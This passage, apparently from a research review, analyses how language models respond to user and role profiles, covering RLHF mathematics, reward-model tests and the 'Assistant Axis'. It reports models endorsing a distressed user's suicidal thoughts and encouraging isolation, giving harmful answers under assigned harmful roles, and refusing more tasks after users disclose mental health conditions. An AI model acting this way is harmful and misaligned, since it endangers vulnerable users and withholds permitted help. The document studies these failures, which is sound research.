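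Song and colleagues used a different method and got a much weaker result. They took 104 real questions, each with five prewritten replies, and calculated the probability that each of seven models assigned to each reply. Earlier research had linked the replies to values such as security or benevolence by asking people how closely each one matched their own thinking. Song and colleagues gave the models demographic roles, such as a man or a left-wing person, and measured how their values shifted compared with having no role. They then compared these shifts with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. In the table, 1 means a shift went in the same direction as the human difference, 0 means it was unrelated, and −1 means it went in the opposite direction.

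| Role | Questionnaire (40 items) | Probability of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | .68 | −.59 |
| Female | .06 | .62 |
| Aged 20–39 | .95 | −.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | .89 | .05 |
| Right-wing | .70 | −.69 |
| Left-wing | .86 | .65 |
| No university education | .53 | −.40 |
| University education | .10 | .35 |
| Mean | .60 | −.03 |

The signs of the shifts in reply probabilities follow a pattern, although Song and colleagues call the shifts incoherent. Moving towards women's values means moving away from men's, so a positive figure for the female role and a negative one for the male role both indicate a shift towards women's values. Both political roles moved the models towards left-wing values, and both educational roles moved them towards the values of university graduates. The figures within each pair are also nearly equal in size. This is what one would expect if the models reacted to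 being given a role but hardly to which role it was.

That would be the "shallow persona detection" that Harry and colleagues claimed to have found. Comparing the roles directly with each other would be a better test, as it would for the Chameleon profiles. The method is also limited to demographic roles, which leave the model to infer a person's psychology, and it scores replies that the model might never write. In a check without roles, the researchers mixed the five prepared replies with ten of the model's own, and the most probable prepared reply typically ranked fourth.

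The questionnaire shifts were in the right direction but, relative to the normal spread between values, more than three times the size of the human differences. A survey simulated this way would show old and young respondents disagreeing far more than real ones do.

### Decisions

The best-known evidence that roles fail to affect behaviour comes from *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025). They tested 12 assistants, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to Llama-3.1-405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. One role told the model to be agreeable, and another told it to have strong self-regulation, meaning self-control in pursuit of goals. The researchers worded each role in three ways and compared the results with those from ordinary assistant prompts.

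For each role, the researchers chose a task that human research links to the trait. Agreeable people tend to give way to others, so the models told to be agreeable answered moral dilemmas, then saw them again with a user's contrary opinion. The researchers counted how often the models switched to the user's side. People with strong self-regulation tend to take fewer risks, so the models given that trait played a card game in which good cards earned points and bad cards lost them. The models chose how many of the 32 cards to turn over.

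Han and colleagues then used a model's scores in a regression to predict whether it had received the role. A coefficient of 0 means the score does not help predict this.

| Role | Coefficient for the matching self-report | Coefficient for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (giving way to the user) |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

These are log odds. When the model's self-reported agreeableness score was one standard deviation higher, the odds that it had the agreeable role were 37 to 81 times as high, with the other traits held constant. The corresponding multiplier for giving way to the user was 0.95 to 1.38. At least one wording of the agreeable role had a small but statistically significant effect on behaviour, but none of the effects on risk-taking was significant.

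The coefficients measure how reliably a score reveals the role, not how far the role moved the score, so a small but consistent shift can produce a large coefficient. The regression also estimated one effect for all 12 models, so if the agreeable role made some models give way more and others less, the changes would partly cancel out. And a considerate person wouldn't necessarily change their mind about a moral dilemma because a stranger disagrees. The result is good evidence that these roles had no consistent effect on these two tasks, but it doesn't show that roles in general don't affect decisions.

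A newer test, *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), found that models' decisions do follow assigned roles, though less accurately than their self-reports do. It has 11 short scenarios, each matched to one narrow aspect of a Big Five trait. The model chose a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate or how much extra to pay, and then explained its choice. GPT-5.4 scored the choice and explanation together from 1 to 5, and the researchers adjusted these scores to the range found in people. The roles were meant to produce a score of 4 for a high trait and 2 for a low one. The table gives the average distance from those targets for some of the 14 models.

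| Model | Self-reports | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | .121 | .545 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .189 | .561 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .313 | .537 |
| GPT-4o | .477 | .494 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | .581 | .551 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | .941 | .918 |

In 12 of the 14 models, decisions were further from the target than self-reports were. The gap was wide for the newer models mainly because their self-reports were so accurate. Their decisions were about as far from the target as those of the much older GPT-4o.

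A model that ignored its role, scoring the same in both, would miss the targets by at least 1 on average. A score of 3 in both roles, for example, would miss each target by 1. Most of the models missed by between .4 and .7, so their decisions responded to the role. Only the tiny Qwen3-1.7B came close to ignoring it. Some of the remaining misses may come from exaggerating the role, because a score of 4.6 in a high role is as far from the target as a score of 3.4.

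People don't act exactly as they describe themselves either. When Yang and colleagues gave the scenarios to Chinese volunteers, the correlation between questionnaire scores and decisions ranged from .21 for trust to .54 for productiveness. This is partly because a broad trait is a weak predictor of one particular choice. The design in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is useful here because it supplements the Big Five with questions about the particular policy and situation in the task.

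Models may also fail to apply a role when the scenario doesn't mention it. Yang and colleagues had models list their traits, pick out those that mattered in the situation and plan a consistent action before deciding. This reduced the gap between self-reports and decisions in 12 of 13 models, by 21 percent on average. In a comparison on seven models, a simple reminder of the persona produced about four-fifths of the reduction, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not help on average. The researchers ran this test only once per model, but if the result holds, some of the failure comes from how models use a role when they decide, and a better prompt can partly correct it.

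### Hostile and immoral characters

Safety training teaches assistants to avoid deceit and cruelty, which could make deceitful or cruel characters harder for them to play. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character's profile and a scene, and was instructed to perform as an expert actor. A language model then deducted points for anything out of character.

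Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons and 3.14 for flawed but good characters to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. The drop was about the same whether the prompt told the model that it was the character or that it was playing the character, and letting the model reason first did not help.

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety alignment, but they did not measure how much safety training any model had received. They point to Claude Opus 4.1, which they regard as highly aligned and which scored only 2.48 for villains, but DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Max scored even lower, at 2.41 and 2.33. The results for individual traits also fit this explanation poorly. Characters with negative traits lost slightly more points on average than those with positive ones, 3.41 against 3.16. But loyal paragons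 lost 3.43 points and cruel villains 3.33, and there is no obvious reason why safety training would make loyalty harder to play than cruelty.

In the example that Yi and colleagues discuss at most length, Claude Opus 4.1 had to play two scheming fantasy rulers, and it turned their battle of wits into a shouting match with insults and physical threats. Refusal does not explain this, because the model did write a scene, and a model that could only be kind would probably not have written the threats. Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.0 Flash also had no trouble becoming hostile when they learned that a customer was disagreeable. The models seem to struggle with subtle manipulation. They may have learned to avoid deceit in particular, as Yi and colleagues suggest, or they may be poor at plotting, which requires a character to hide an aim and plan several moves ahead. Testing models on honourable spies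 and blunt, stupid villains would help to separate these explanations. If models played the spies badly and the villains well, the characters' morality would not be the problem.

A low fidelity score can also reflect behaviour that a developer wants. In a novel, a schemer who reveals the plan is a badly written character. But in a long private conversation with a vulnerable user, a manipulative character would be manipulating a real person, and a developer might reasonably want the model to soften the role. Both count as failures in a fidelity score. For simulated customers and survey respondents, the egoists may matter more than the villains, because ordinary people are often selfish but seldom evil. If models make simulated customers more considerate than real ones, a company that tests a price rise or a queueing system on them will underestimate complaints.

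## Why preference training could make a model less sensitive to profiles

Harry and colleagues attribute persona rigidity to heavy alignment training, but they do not work out how training would cause it. A plausible mechanism follows from the mathematics of RLHF. If the reward favours the same style for every user, enough training will push all the model's answers towards that style.

### Patterns that resemble persona rigidity

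Researchers often use the phrase "mode collapse" for several different faults, so evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence of another.

Persona rigidity is a failure to use information that the model has. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) reports a clear case, though it involves a fixed routine rather than a manner of speaking. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to ask people about their preferences before helping with a medical reasoning task. The model asked eight users, including a violin maker who cared about pacing and a doctor who cared about clinical depth, the same three questions about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. It may have had no information about a user when it asked the first question, but it had two answers by the time it asked the third.

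Default collapse concerns prompts that leave the perspective open. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that recommends a recipe with animal products unless it knows that the user is vegan. This assistant has a narrow default, but it is not rigid, because it changes its recommendation once a user mentions being vegan.

Low output diversity means that a model gives similar answers each time it gets the same prompt. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma models keep naming fictional characters Elara. When asked to choose randomly between equally likely options, the models in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave the same option more than 94 percent of the time. A model with low output diversity could still be very sensitive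 to profiles if, for example, it greeted every anxious user with one stock sentence and every confident user with another.

Harry and colleagues cite research on low diversity in support of persona rigidity, but low diversity does not establish persona rigidity. It is also not always a fault. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a finding that, after alignment, answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Many of those questions have one correct answer, so a user would want the model to repeat it. Low diversity is not universal either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary more than the data they should match.

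A model that refuses can tell what the profile calls for but declines to provide it. For example, it might know how a manipulative character would talk and still say that it would rather not play one. Dierking and colleagues call this a "won't" failure, and use "can't" failure for cases where the model is unable to tell which answer fits. A refusal can even be a sign that the model is sensitive to a user's profile. The assistants that Yildirim tested refused more tasks after a user disclosed a mental health condition.

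Finally, a developer may want the model to have a stable character, which becomes rigid only when it stops the model from giving each person what they need. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a long conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress. The user became attached to the model and spoke of leaving the world behind, and the model endorsed the idea. The researchers then replayed the user's messages while keeping the model's internal activations within the range typical of an assistant. The model still engaged with the user, but it suggested contact with other people and treated the suicidal thoughts as signs of serious distress. Its character changed less over the conversation, and its answers suited the user better.

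### The formula behind RLHF

RLHF rewards a model for high-scoring responses and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Formally, for each prompt $x$, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $y$ is a response, $r$ is its reward, and $x$ is the prompt, including any profile. $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ give each response's probability before and after RLHF, and the KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty smaller, so $\beta$ represents training pressure. The starting point is usually an SFT model, but the formula also applies to a base model, which the example below uses.

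At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot bring any gain. This means that $r - \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ must have the same value for every response to a given prompt. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y')}}.$$

A response's new probability is its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, divided by a total that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

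Dierking and colleagues use $\beta$ in this sense, but many papers define it as the inverse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, multiply the penalty by $\beta$ and write $e^{r/\beta}$. A large $\beta$ in their notation means little training pressure, and a $\beta$ of 0.2 corresponds to 5 here. They also show that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the formula covers both methods.

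### An anxious user and a confident one

Suppose a base model can open its answer about tomorrow's talk either by reassuring the user or by going straight to practical steps. It opens with reassurance 80 percent of the time if the profile describes an anxious user and 20 percent of the time if it describes a confident one, a gap of 60 percentage points. These figures are invented, but a base model could well behave this way, since people reassure anxious people more often.

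Now suppose the reward doesn't depend on the profile and gives practical steps 1 point more than reassurance for both users. Under the formula, training divides the odds of reassurance by $e^{\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, the odds for the anxious user fall from .8/.2 = 4 to 4/2.72 = 1.47, which lowers the probability of reassurance from .80 to .60. For the confident user, the odds fall from .25 to .092, which lowers the probability from .20 to .08.

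| Training pressure ($\beta$) | Reassurance for the anxious user | Reassurance for the confident user | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before RLHF) | .80 | .20 | .60 | 16 |
| 1 | .60 | .08 | .51 | 16 |
| 3 | .17 | .01 | .15 | 16 |
| 5 | .03 | .002 | .02 | 16 |

At $\beta = 5$, if one answer were collected for each user, both answers would have practical openings about 97 percent of the time. A model that always chose the more probable opening would give both users the same kind of opening at any $\beta$ above 1.39. In either case, an observer would probably conclude that the model ignores the profile.

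Yet the profile still has an effect. RLHF divides both users' odds of reassurance by the same number, so the odds remain 16 times as high for the anxious user. Reassurance is now rare for both users, but a sample of thousands of answers would still show the difference.

A more explicit prompt could also bring the reassurance back. If the base model opened with reassurance 99.9 percent of the time when the prompt directly asked for it, the trained model would still do so 87 percent of the time at $\beta = 5$. The real figure would probably be higher, because reward models generally favour answers that follow instructions. This fits PresenceBench, where explicit guidance shortened answers much more than percentages describing the user's state did.

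Training pressure that hides a profile's effect under a blind reward exaggerates it when the reward takes the profile into account. Suppose reassurance earns 1 point more than practical steps for the anxious user and 1 point less for the confident user. At $\beta = 1$, the model reassures the anxious user 92 percent of the time and the confident one 8 percent, a gap of .83. The gap grows to .98 at $\beta = 3$ and is nearly 1 at $\beta = 5$. Strong training pressure therefore does not make a model rigid by itself.

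A reward that ignores the profile also leaves the model's sensitivity unchanged unless it favours one manner over the other. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that training does not change the relative probabilities of two responses that earn the same reward. If raters did not care how an answer opened, the gap would stay at .60 however hard the developers trained the model.

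The gap can grow before it shrinks. Suppose a base model opens with reassurance for 98 percent of anxious users and 75 percent of confident ones. At $\beta = 2$, a profile-blind reward for practical steps lowers these figures to 87 and 29 percent, so the gap grows from 23 to 58 percentage points. It shrinks again only under stronger pressure. A model could therefore look more sensitive to profiles after a little preference training and less sensitive after a lot.

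The formula describes the best possible result for each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, its training stops before the optimum, and few of its training prompts may contain a psychological profile. What it learns from ordinary prompts then affects its answers to prompts with profiles in ways the formula does not cover. Real training might destroy the ratio of 16 as well as hide it. Dierking and colleagues tested this possibility by training models under increasing pressure.

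### Pooled raters and small majorities

The reward in the example might seem contrived, but ordinary preference data could easily produce it. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

A 1-point difference in reward corresponds to a .73 probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. Suppose 73 percent of raters are calm and prefer practical steps, while the other 27 percent are nervous and prefer reassurance. If the reward model has no information about which raters are nervous, it will learn to score practical steps 1 point higher for everyone.

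Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects a rater's choice but is absent from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or what they were trying to judge. They proved that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that raters prefer it to the alternatives.

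This rule can ignore how much a response matters to a person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 percent of customers are well off and each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20 percent each gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant gains customers an average of .2 × 10 − .8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but responses that mention it lose 80 percent of the comparisons. The reward model will score those responses lower, and RLHF will teach the chatbot to mention the grant less.

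Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison does not record how strongly the person preferred one answer to the other.

The argument depends on the user's profile being hidden. If developers put a profile in the prompt, show it to the raters and ask them which answer would suit that person, the reward model can learn that anxious users need different answers. Pooling is therefore a reason to expect a reward model to ignore profiles when its training data lacks them, but it is not an argument against preference training that includes profiles.

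A reward model that can't see the user's profile will also be right much of the time, because people with different needs often want the same things from an answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the answer that suited a particular user. Without the user's profile, they were right 70 to 75 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The paper attributes this to widely shared preferences, such as clear structure and practical advice. Adding the raw profile to the input was not enough to achieve the remaining possible gains, but a method that first planned how to use the profile did better. A reward model evidently also has to work out what the profile implies about the answer the user wants.

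Training can then make a model almost always give the response that only a slight majority of raters prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51 percent of raters prefer one response and 49 percent prefer another. A model that maximised the reward without any penalty would always give the first.

With a penalty, the result depends on $\beta$. The Bradley–Terry model converts a majority of 51 to 49 into a reward difference of only .04. If the base model gives both responses equally often, the trained model gives the majority's preferred response 51 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$, 60 percent at $\beta = 10$ and 98 percent at $\beta = 100$. These values are plausible, since GX-Chen and colleagues discuss a setting equivalent to $\beta = 1000$, at which the model gives effectively one answer. They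 stress that an algorithm that optimizes perfectly will produce this collapse, because the collapsed model is the optimum of the objective.

The base model can distort the result too. At $\beta = 1$, the trained odds are the base model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Xiao and colleagues describe a case in which people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, but a language model's answers favour apples by 90 to 10. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model could produce this result if the base model already favoured apples by about 79 to 21. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority view practically disappears, "preference collapse".

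They found the conditions for such a collapse in two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they drew two random responses to a prompt, the model before RLHF often gave one of them nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which usually makes a long response much less probable than a short one.

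The base model's influence can make answers depend on the profile, an advantage that Xiao and colleagues do not discuss. It accounts for all the difference between the two users in the example. The training objective that Xiao and colleagues propose would match the raters' 73 to 27 split, but with a blind reward it would give every user the same 27 percent chance of reassurance.

Raters can also narrow a model's style even when they agree. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that raters favour text that a base model finds probable, even when the answers are equally correct. A familiar phrase such as "It's completely normal to feel nervous" may therefore beat an equally good but less common one. Some narrowing has nothing to do with raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that two researchers traced one model's habit of writing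 about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. If a model's stock style comes from examples like these, a better reward might leave much of it in place.

### The Chameleon reward-model test

Harry and colleagues directly tested how reward models respond to a profile. GPT-4o first answered each of their 127 questions without a profile. Three reward models, ArmoRM-8B, DeBERTa-RM and Skywork-8B, then scored each answer seven times. In one scoring, the input contained only the question and the answer. In the other six, it began with one of the six cards, this time presented as a user profile.

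The table gives the difference from the score without a profile as Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

| Reward model | Distressed | Driven | Self-actualized | Supportive | Nonconformist | Risk-seeking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | +0.76 | +0.31 | +0.77 | +0.58 | +0.71 | +0.61 | +0.62 |
| DeBERTa-RM | −1.08 | −1.11 | −0.91 | −0.90 | −0.89 | −1.16 | −1.01 |
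| Skywork-8B | −1.12 | −1.02 | −1.09 | −1.02 | −1.07 | −1.12 | −1.07 |

Harry and colleagues emphasise the distressed user, whose profile raised ArmoRM's score by 0.76 and lowered Skywork's by 1.12. They call this the "Vulnerable User Paradox" and warn that a model will learn to prioritise vulnerable users if trained with ArmoRM and to neglect them if trained with Skywork.

However, most of the shift is common to all six profiles. ArmoRM raised the score for every profile, and the other two reward models lowered it for every profile. Compared with the average profile, the distressed user's score was only about 0.14 higher with ArmoRM, 0.07 lower with DeBERTa and 0.05 lower with Skywork. ArmoRM raised the self-actualized user's score slightly more than the distressed user's, and Skywork lowered the risk-seeking user's score just as much as the distressed user's. ArmoRM's shift varied somewhat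 between profiles, with the driven user gaining less than half as much as the distressed one, while Skywork's hardly varied.

The common shift might be a response to any long text before the question. Harry and colleagues did not try a neutral text of the same length in the Chameleon test, so they cannot separate the effect of a psychological profile from the effect of extra text. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) included a similar control, a scrambled profile. It tests an evaluator that judges answers on behalf of a particular user of a Chinese AI assistant. The user profiles are not psychological, but cover things like age, schooling and how often the person complains. With the response held fixed, adding the true profile moved the evaluator's preference from 62.5 to 54.8 percent. Scrambling the profile removed 57 percent of that shift, so more than half of the effect depended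 on what the profile contained, and the rest came from having a profile of some sort.

A lower score can also be correct. GPT-4o wrote its answers without knowing anything about the user. Once the input describes a distressed person, a generic answer may be worse than it seemed, and a good reward model should then lower its score. Harry and colleagues argue that two reward models cannot both be right when one raises the score and the other lowers it. This is true if the scores are meant to predict how much the user will like the answer, but a score's overall level may not have that meaning.

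Rafailov and colleagues explain that under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted preference between two responses to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 points to the score of every response to one prompt would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged. A reward model trained only on comparisons therefore has no fixed zero point for each prompt, and the scores from two equally accurate reward models could easily shift in opposite directions when a profile is added.

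Such a shift also has no effect on the RLHF optimum. If a profile adds an amount $f$ to the reward of every response, the formula's numerator and denominator both gain a factor of $e^{\beta f}$, which cancels. Suppose a reward model gives reassurance 2 points and practical steps 1 point for the anxious user, and 5 and 4 points for the confident user. Reassurance leads by 1 point in both cases, so training would push the model towards it equally strongly for both users. The shift could still matter if a developer used the raw scores for something else, such as choosing which conversations to keep as training data.

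So the warning about neglected users does not follow from the test. The researchers scored only one response to each question. To find out what a model would learn, they would have had to score at least two different responses, such as a reassuring one and a practical one, and see whether the difference between their scores changed with the profile. They also suggest that models are state-blind because the reward signal is inconsistent, but the inconsistency they found is between three reward models. A developer who uses one of them gets a single signal, which may be consistent.

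### If scores never depended on the profile

Harry and colleagues judged the reward models against a state-invariance principle, which they write as

$$RM(r \mid q, a_i) = RM(r \mid q, a_j) \quad \text{for all profiles } a_i, a_j,$$

where $r$ now stands for the response and $q$ for the question. The same response to the same question should get the same score, whoever the user is. They compare this to grading a teacher, who should not lose marks for having students who struggle.

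The principle conflicts with their other ideal, that a model should adapt its answers to the user. If a reward model satisfied the principle for every response, it would give reassurance the same reward for the confident user as for the anxious one, as the blind reward does in the worked example. Under the formula, RLHF with such a reward can never raise the odds ratio above the base model's 16. Such training could preserve or hide the base model's existing adaptation, but it could not teach the model anything new about which users need reassurance.

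The comparison with teachers supports a weaker principle than state-invariance. A fair assessment allows for differences between students, but it would also give credit to a teacher who reassures the anxious student and challenges the confident one. The reward for a response can be written as three parts: its general quality, a shift $f$ that the profile causes for all responses alike, and a remainder that reflects how well this response suits this user. As a training rule, state-invariance forbids both the shift, which is harmless because it cancels in training, and the remainder, which is the only part that can teach adaptation.

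It makes sense to score some aspects of an answer without regard to the user's profile. For example, a reward model should not accept a false medical statement because the user is distressed. A developer could require the accuracy score to stay the same across profiles while allowing the tone score to vary.

### A default assistant persona

Rewards could lead training to favour one manner, and Lu and colleagues looked for such a manner in models' internal activations. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and trickster, and answered 240 questions under five prompts per role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations across its answers to get a list of numbers representing the role. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers as an assistant.

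Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which such lists differ most. The main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. It was very similar in all three models, with correlations above .92 between the roles' positions. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the ordinary assistant was .03 from one end of this direction, but it was well away from both ends of the other main directions. They call the line from the average role to the ordinary assistant the Assistant Axis.

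The axis also affects what the models do. When the researchers told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. After they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing activations towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful role. A stronger pull towards the assistant can thus weaken the effect of a role, as the idea of persona rigidity requires.

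Part of this default seems to come from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models towards the assistant end and had them complete the words "My job is to", the completions more often described therapists, consultants and similar helpers. Self-descriptions became friendlier, and in Gemma they also mentioned traits such as anxiety and impatience less often. Lu and colleagues also found nearly the same main directions in Gemma's base and assistant versions, but they fed both the assistant's answers, which would have made the results more alike. Post-training probably selects and strengthens a helpful character that the base model could already produce, as Marks and colleagues also argue.

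The axis helps explain why role profiles and user profiles could give different results. The assistant end is associated with traits such as calm and conscientiousness, and the other end with being bitter, flippant or mercurial. A model has to leave its usual region to play an anxious or hostile person, but it can stay there while helping an anxious person. Strengthening the default might therefore make a model worse at playing the distressed person in the Chameleon experiment without making it worse at calming a distressed user.

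But models hold to their default assistant persona less firmly than the word "rigidity" implies. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant region. When prompts assigned a role likely to comply with harmful requests, models gave harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same requests without a role. In the study by Wei and colleagues, a simple prompt also got a small Llama model to play very agreeable and very disagreeable people convincingly, though a strong pull towards a kind assistant should have made the disagreeable role difficult.

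Users' messages also move the models along the axis. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away from it. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. Messages containing emotional disclosure were among those that moved the models furthest.

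Distressed users changed the models' behaviour a great deal, sometimes for the worse, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models were insensitive to a user's state. In one conversation, Qwen promised a lonely user that it would always be there and encouraged the user's wish to withdraw from other people. In this report's terms, the model was highly sensitive but adapted badly, because it dropped the assistant's manner too easily when the user most needed it.

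Lu and colleagues reduced such failures by holding the model near the assistant end of the axis. They set a minimum for activations along the axis, at roughly the assistant's typical value, and raised any that fell below it. Harmful answers to role-based prompts fell by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Making the models' character more stable therefore did not reduce their measured skill at understanding emotions, though that test did not cover whether they still adapted their tone to different users.

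The three models were smaller than the leading ones and did not reason before answering, and the distressed users were simulated. Lu and colleagues also compared finished assistants with base models, which combines the effects of SFT and every round of preference training. Their results support the existence of a default persona that can compete with an assigned role, but cannot show whether more preference training would strengthen it.

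## Whether heavier alignment training does reduce sensitivity

For alignment training to explain what Harry and colleagues found, three claims have to be true:

1. Models with more alignment training change their answers less when the prompt describes a person or a point of view.
2. The training causes this difference, rather than the model's size, its data or its maker.
3. The effect extends to psychological profiles.

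There is good evidence that some kinds of post-training make models harder to steer, but also evidence that ordinary preference training makes them easier to steer. Nobody seems to have tested whether either effect extends to psychological profiles.

### The Chameleon ranking

The ranking of the three Chameleon models is poor evidence for any of these claims, since Harry and colleagues did not measure how heavily each model was aligned, and Qwen was less sensitive than the supposedly rigid GPT-4o. Comparing each assistant with its own base model would have kept size, pretraining data and maker the same, but the study does not seem to have included any base models. There is some doubt about Llama, because Harry and colleagues call it Llama-3.1-8B, which is strictly the name of Meta's base model. It followed a system prompt and answered in character, so they probably used the Instruct version,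 which had been through SFT and preference training. If so, Llama, the most sensitive of the three, was also an aligned assistant.

If the study did use the base model, the ranking compares one base model with two assistants from other companies. Llama's answers would then have differed more from each other even without profiles, because base models vary more from one attempt to the next.

### Variety lost at each stage of training

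Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much more. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. Each copy had 7 billion parameters and answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks that ranged from mathematics to story writing. The researchers converted the answers to vectors with all-mpnet-base-v2, the same encoder the Chameleon study used, and calculated the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between answers to the same prompt.

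When the same prompt was repeated, the average distance between answers was .32 for the base model and .11 to .12 for the post-trained assistants. These figures are noise floors because they measure how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

Post-training makes a model look less sensitive on raw response similarity even if its response to profiles has not changed, which is a serious problem for any attempt to compare models on this measure. If profiles had no effect on either the Olmo base model or the assistant, the base model would still score about .68 in the Chameleon experiment and the assistant about .89, so the base model would appear far more sensitive. The gap of .2 is more than twice the .078 gap between Llama and Qwen in the Chameleon study. The exact floors would be different for opinion questions, and Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a fairly low temperature, which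 reduces variation, but the direction of the bias is clear.

The results also show that "heavily aligned" is not a single quantity. The table gives the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. The Think version reasons before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
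| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think lost most of its variety during SFT, before any preference training, so preference training was not the main cause. Its SFT data came from only two other models, which probably made the examples alike. Developers trained Instruct from the SFT version of Think with data from more sources. Instruct regained some of the lost variety, but DPO then removed much of what it had regained. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO, kept 93 percent of their variety on average. They learned from automatically scored tasks rather than human preferences, so their results do not show that RLHF preserves variety.

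Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 83 percent of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38 percent remained on a programming test.

Dierking and colleagues cite further evidence of narrowing, including Murthy, Ullman and Hu's (2025) finding that alignment reduces models' conceptual diversity. But a model with low diversity may still adapt its answers to the description it is given. To test whether training makes models less responsive, researchers have to vary the description and see how much the answers change.

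### Base models and their tuned versions

Sorensen and colleagues compared three base models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B) with the assistants their makers had built from them. Each prompt described a task and gave some examples, such as one person's answers to several World Values Survey questions. The model then had to predict that person's next answer. To give the assistants a fair chance, the researchers tried three prompt formats and kept the best result.

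Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, raised it in 7, and made no significant difference in 33. The published counts don't account for the remaining comparison. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, a task very close to what preference training teaches.

The losses were concentrated in tasks where the model had to rely on evidence about a particular person or process over its prior expectations. They did not reflect a general decline in learning from examples. The same method gave 24 comparisons on eight tests of general ability, such as reading comprehension and science questions, and post-training raised accuracy in eight of them and lowered it in two.

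The losses could be small, however. These are the results for the World Values Survey:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Loss, base | Loss, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
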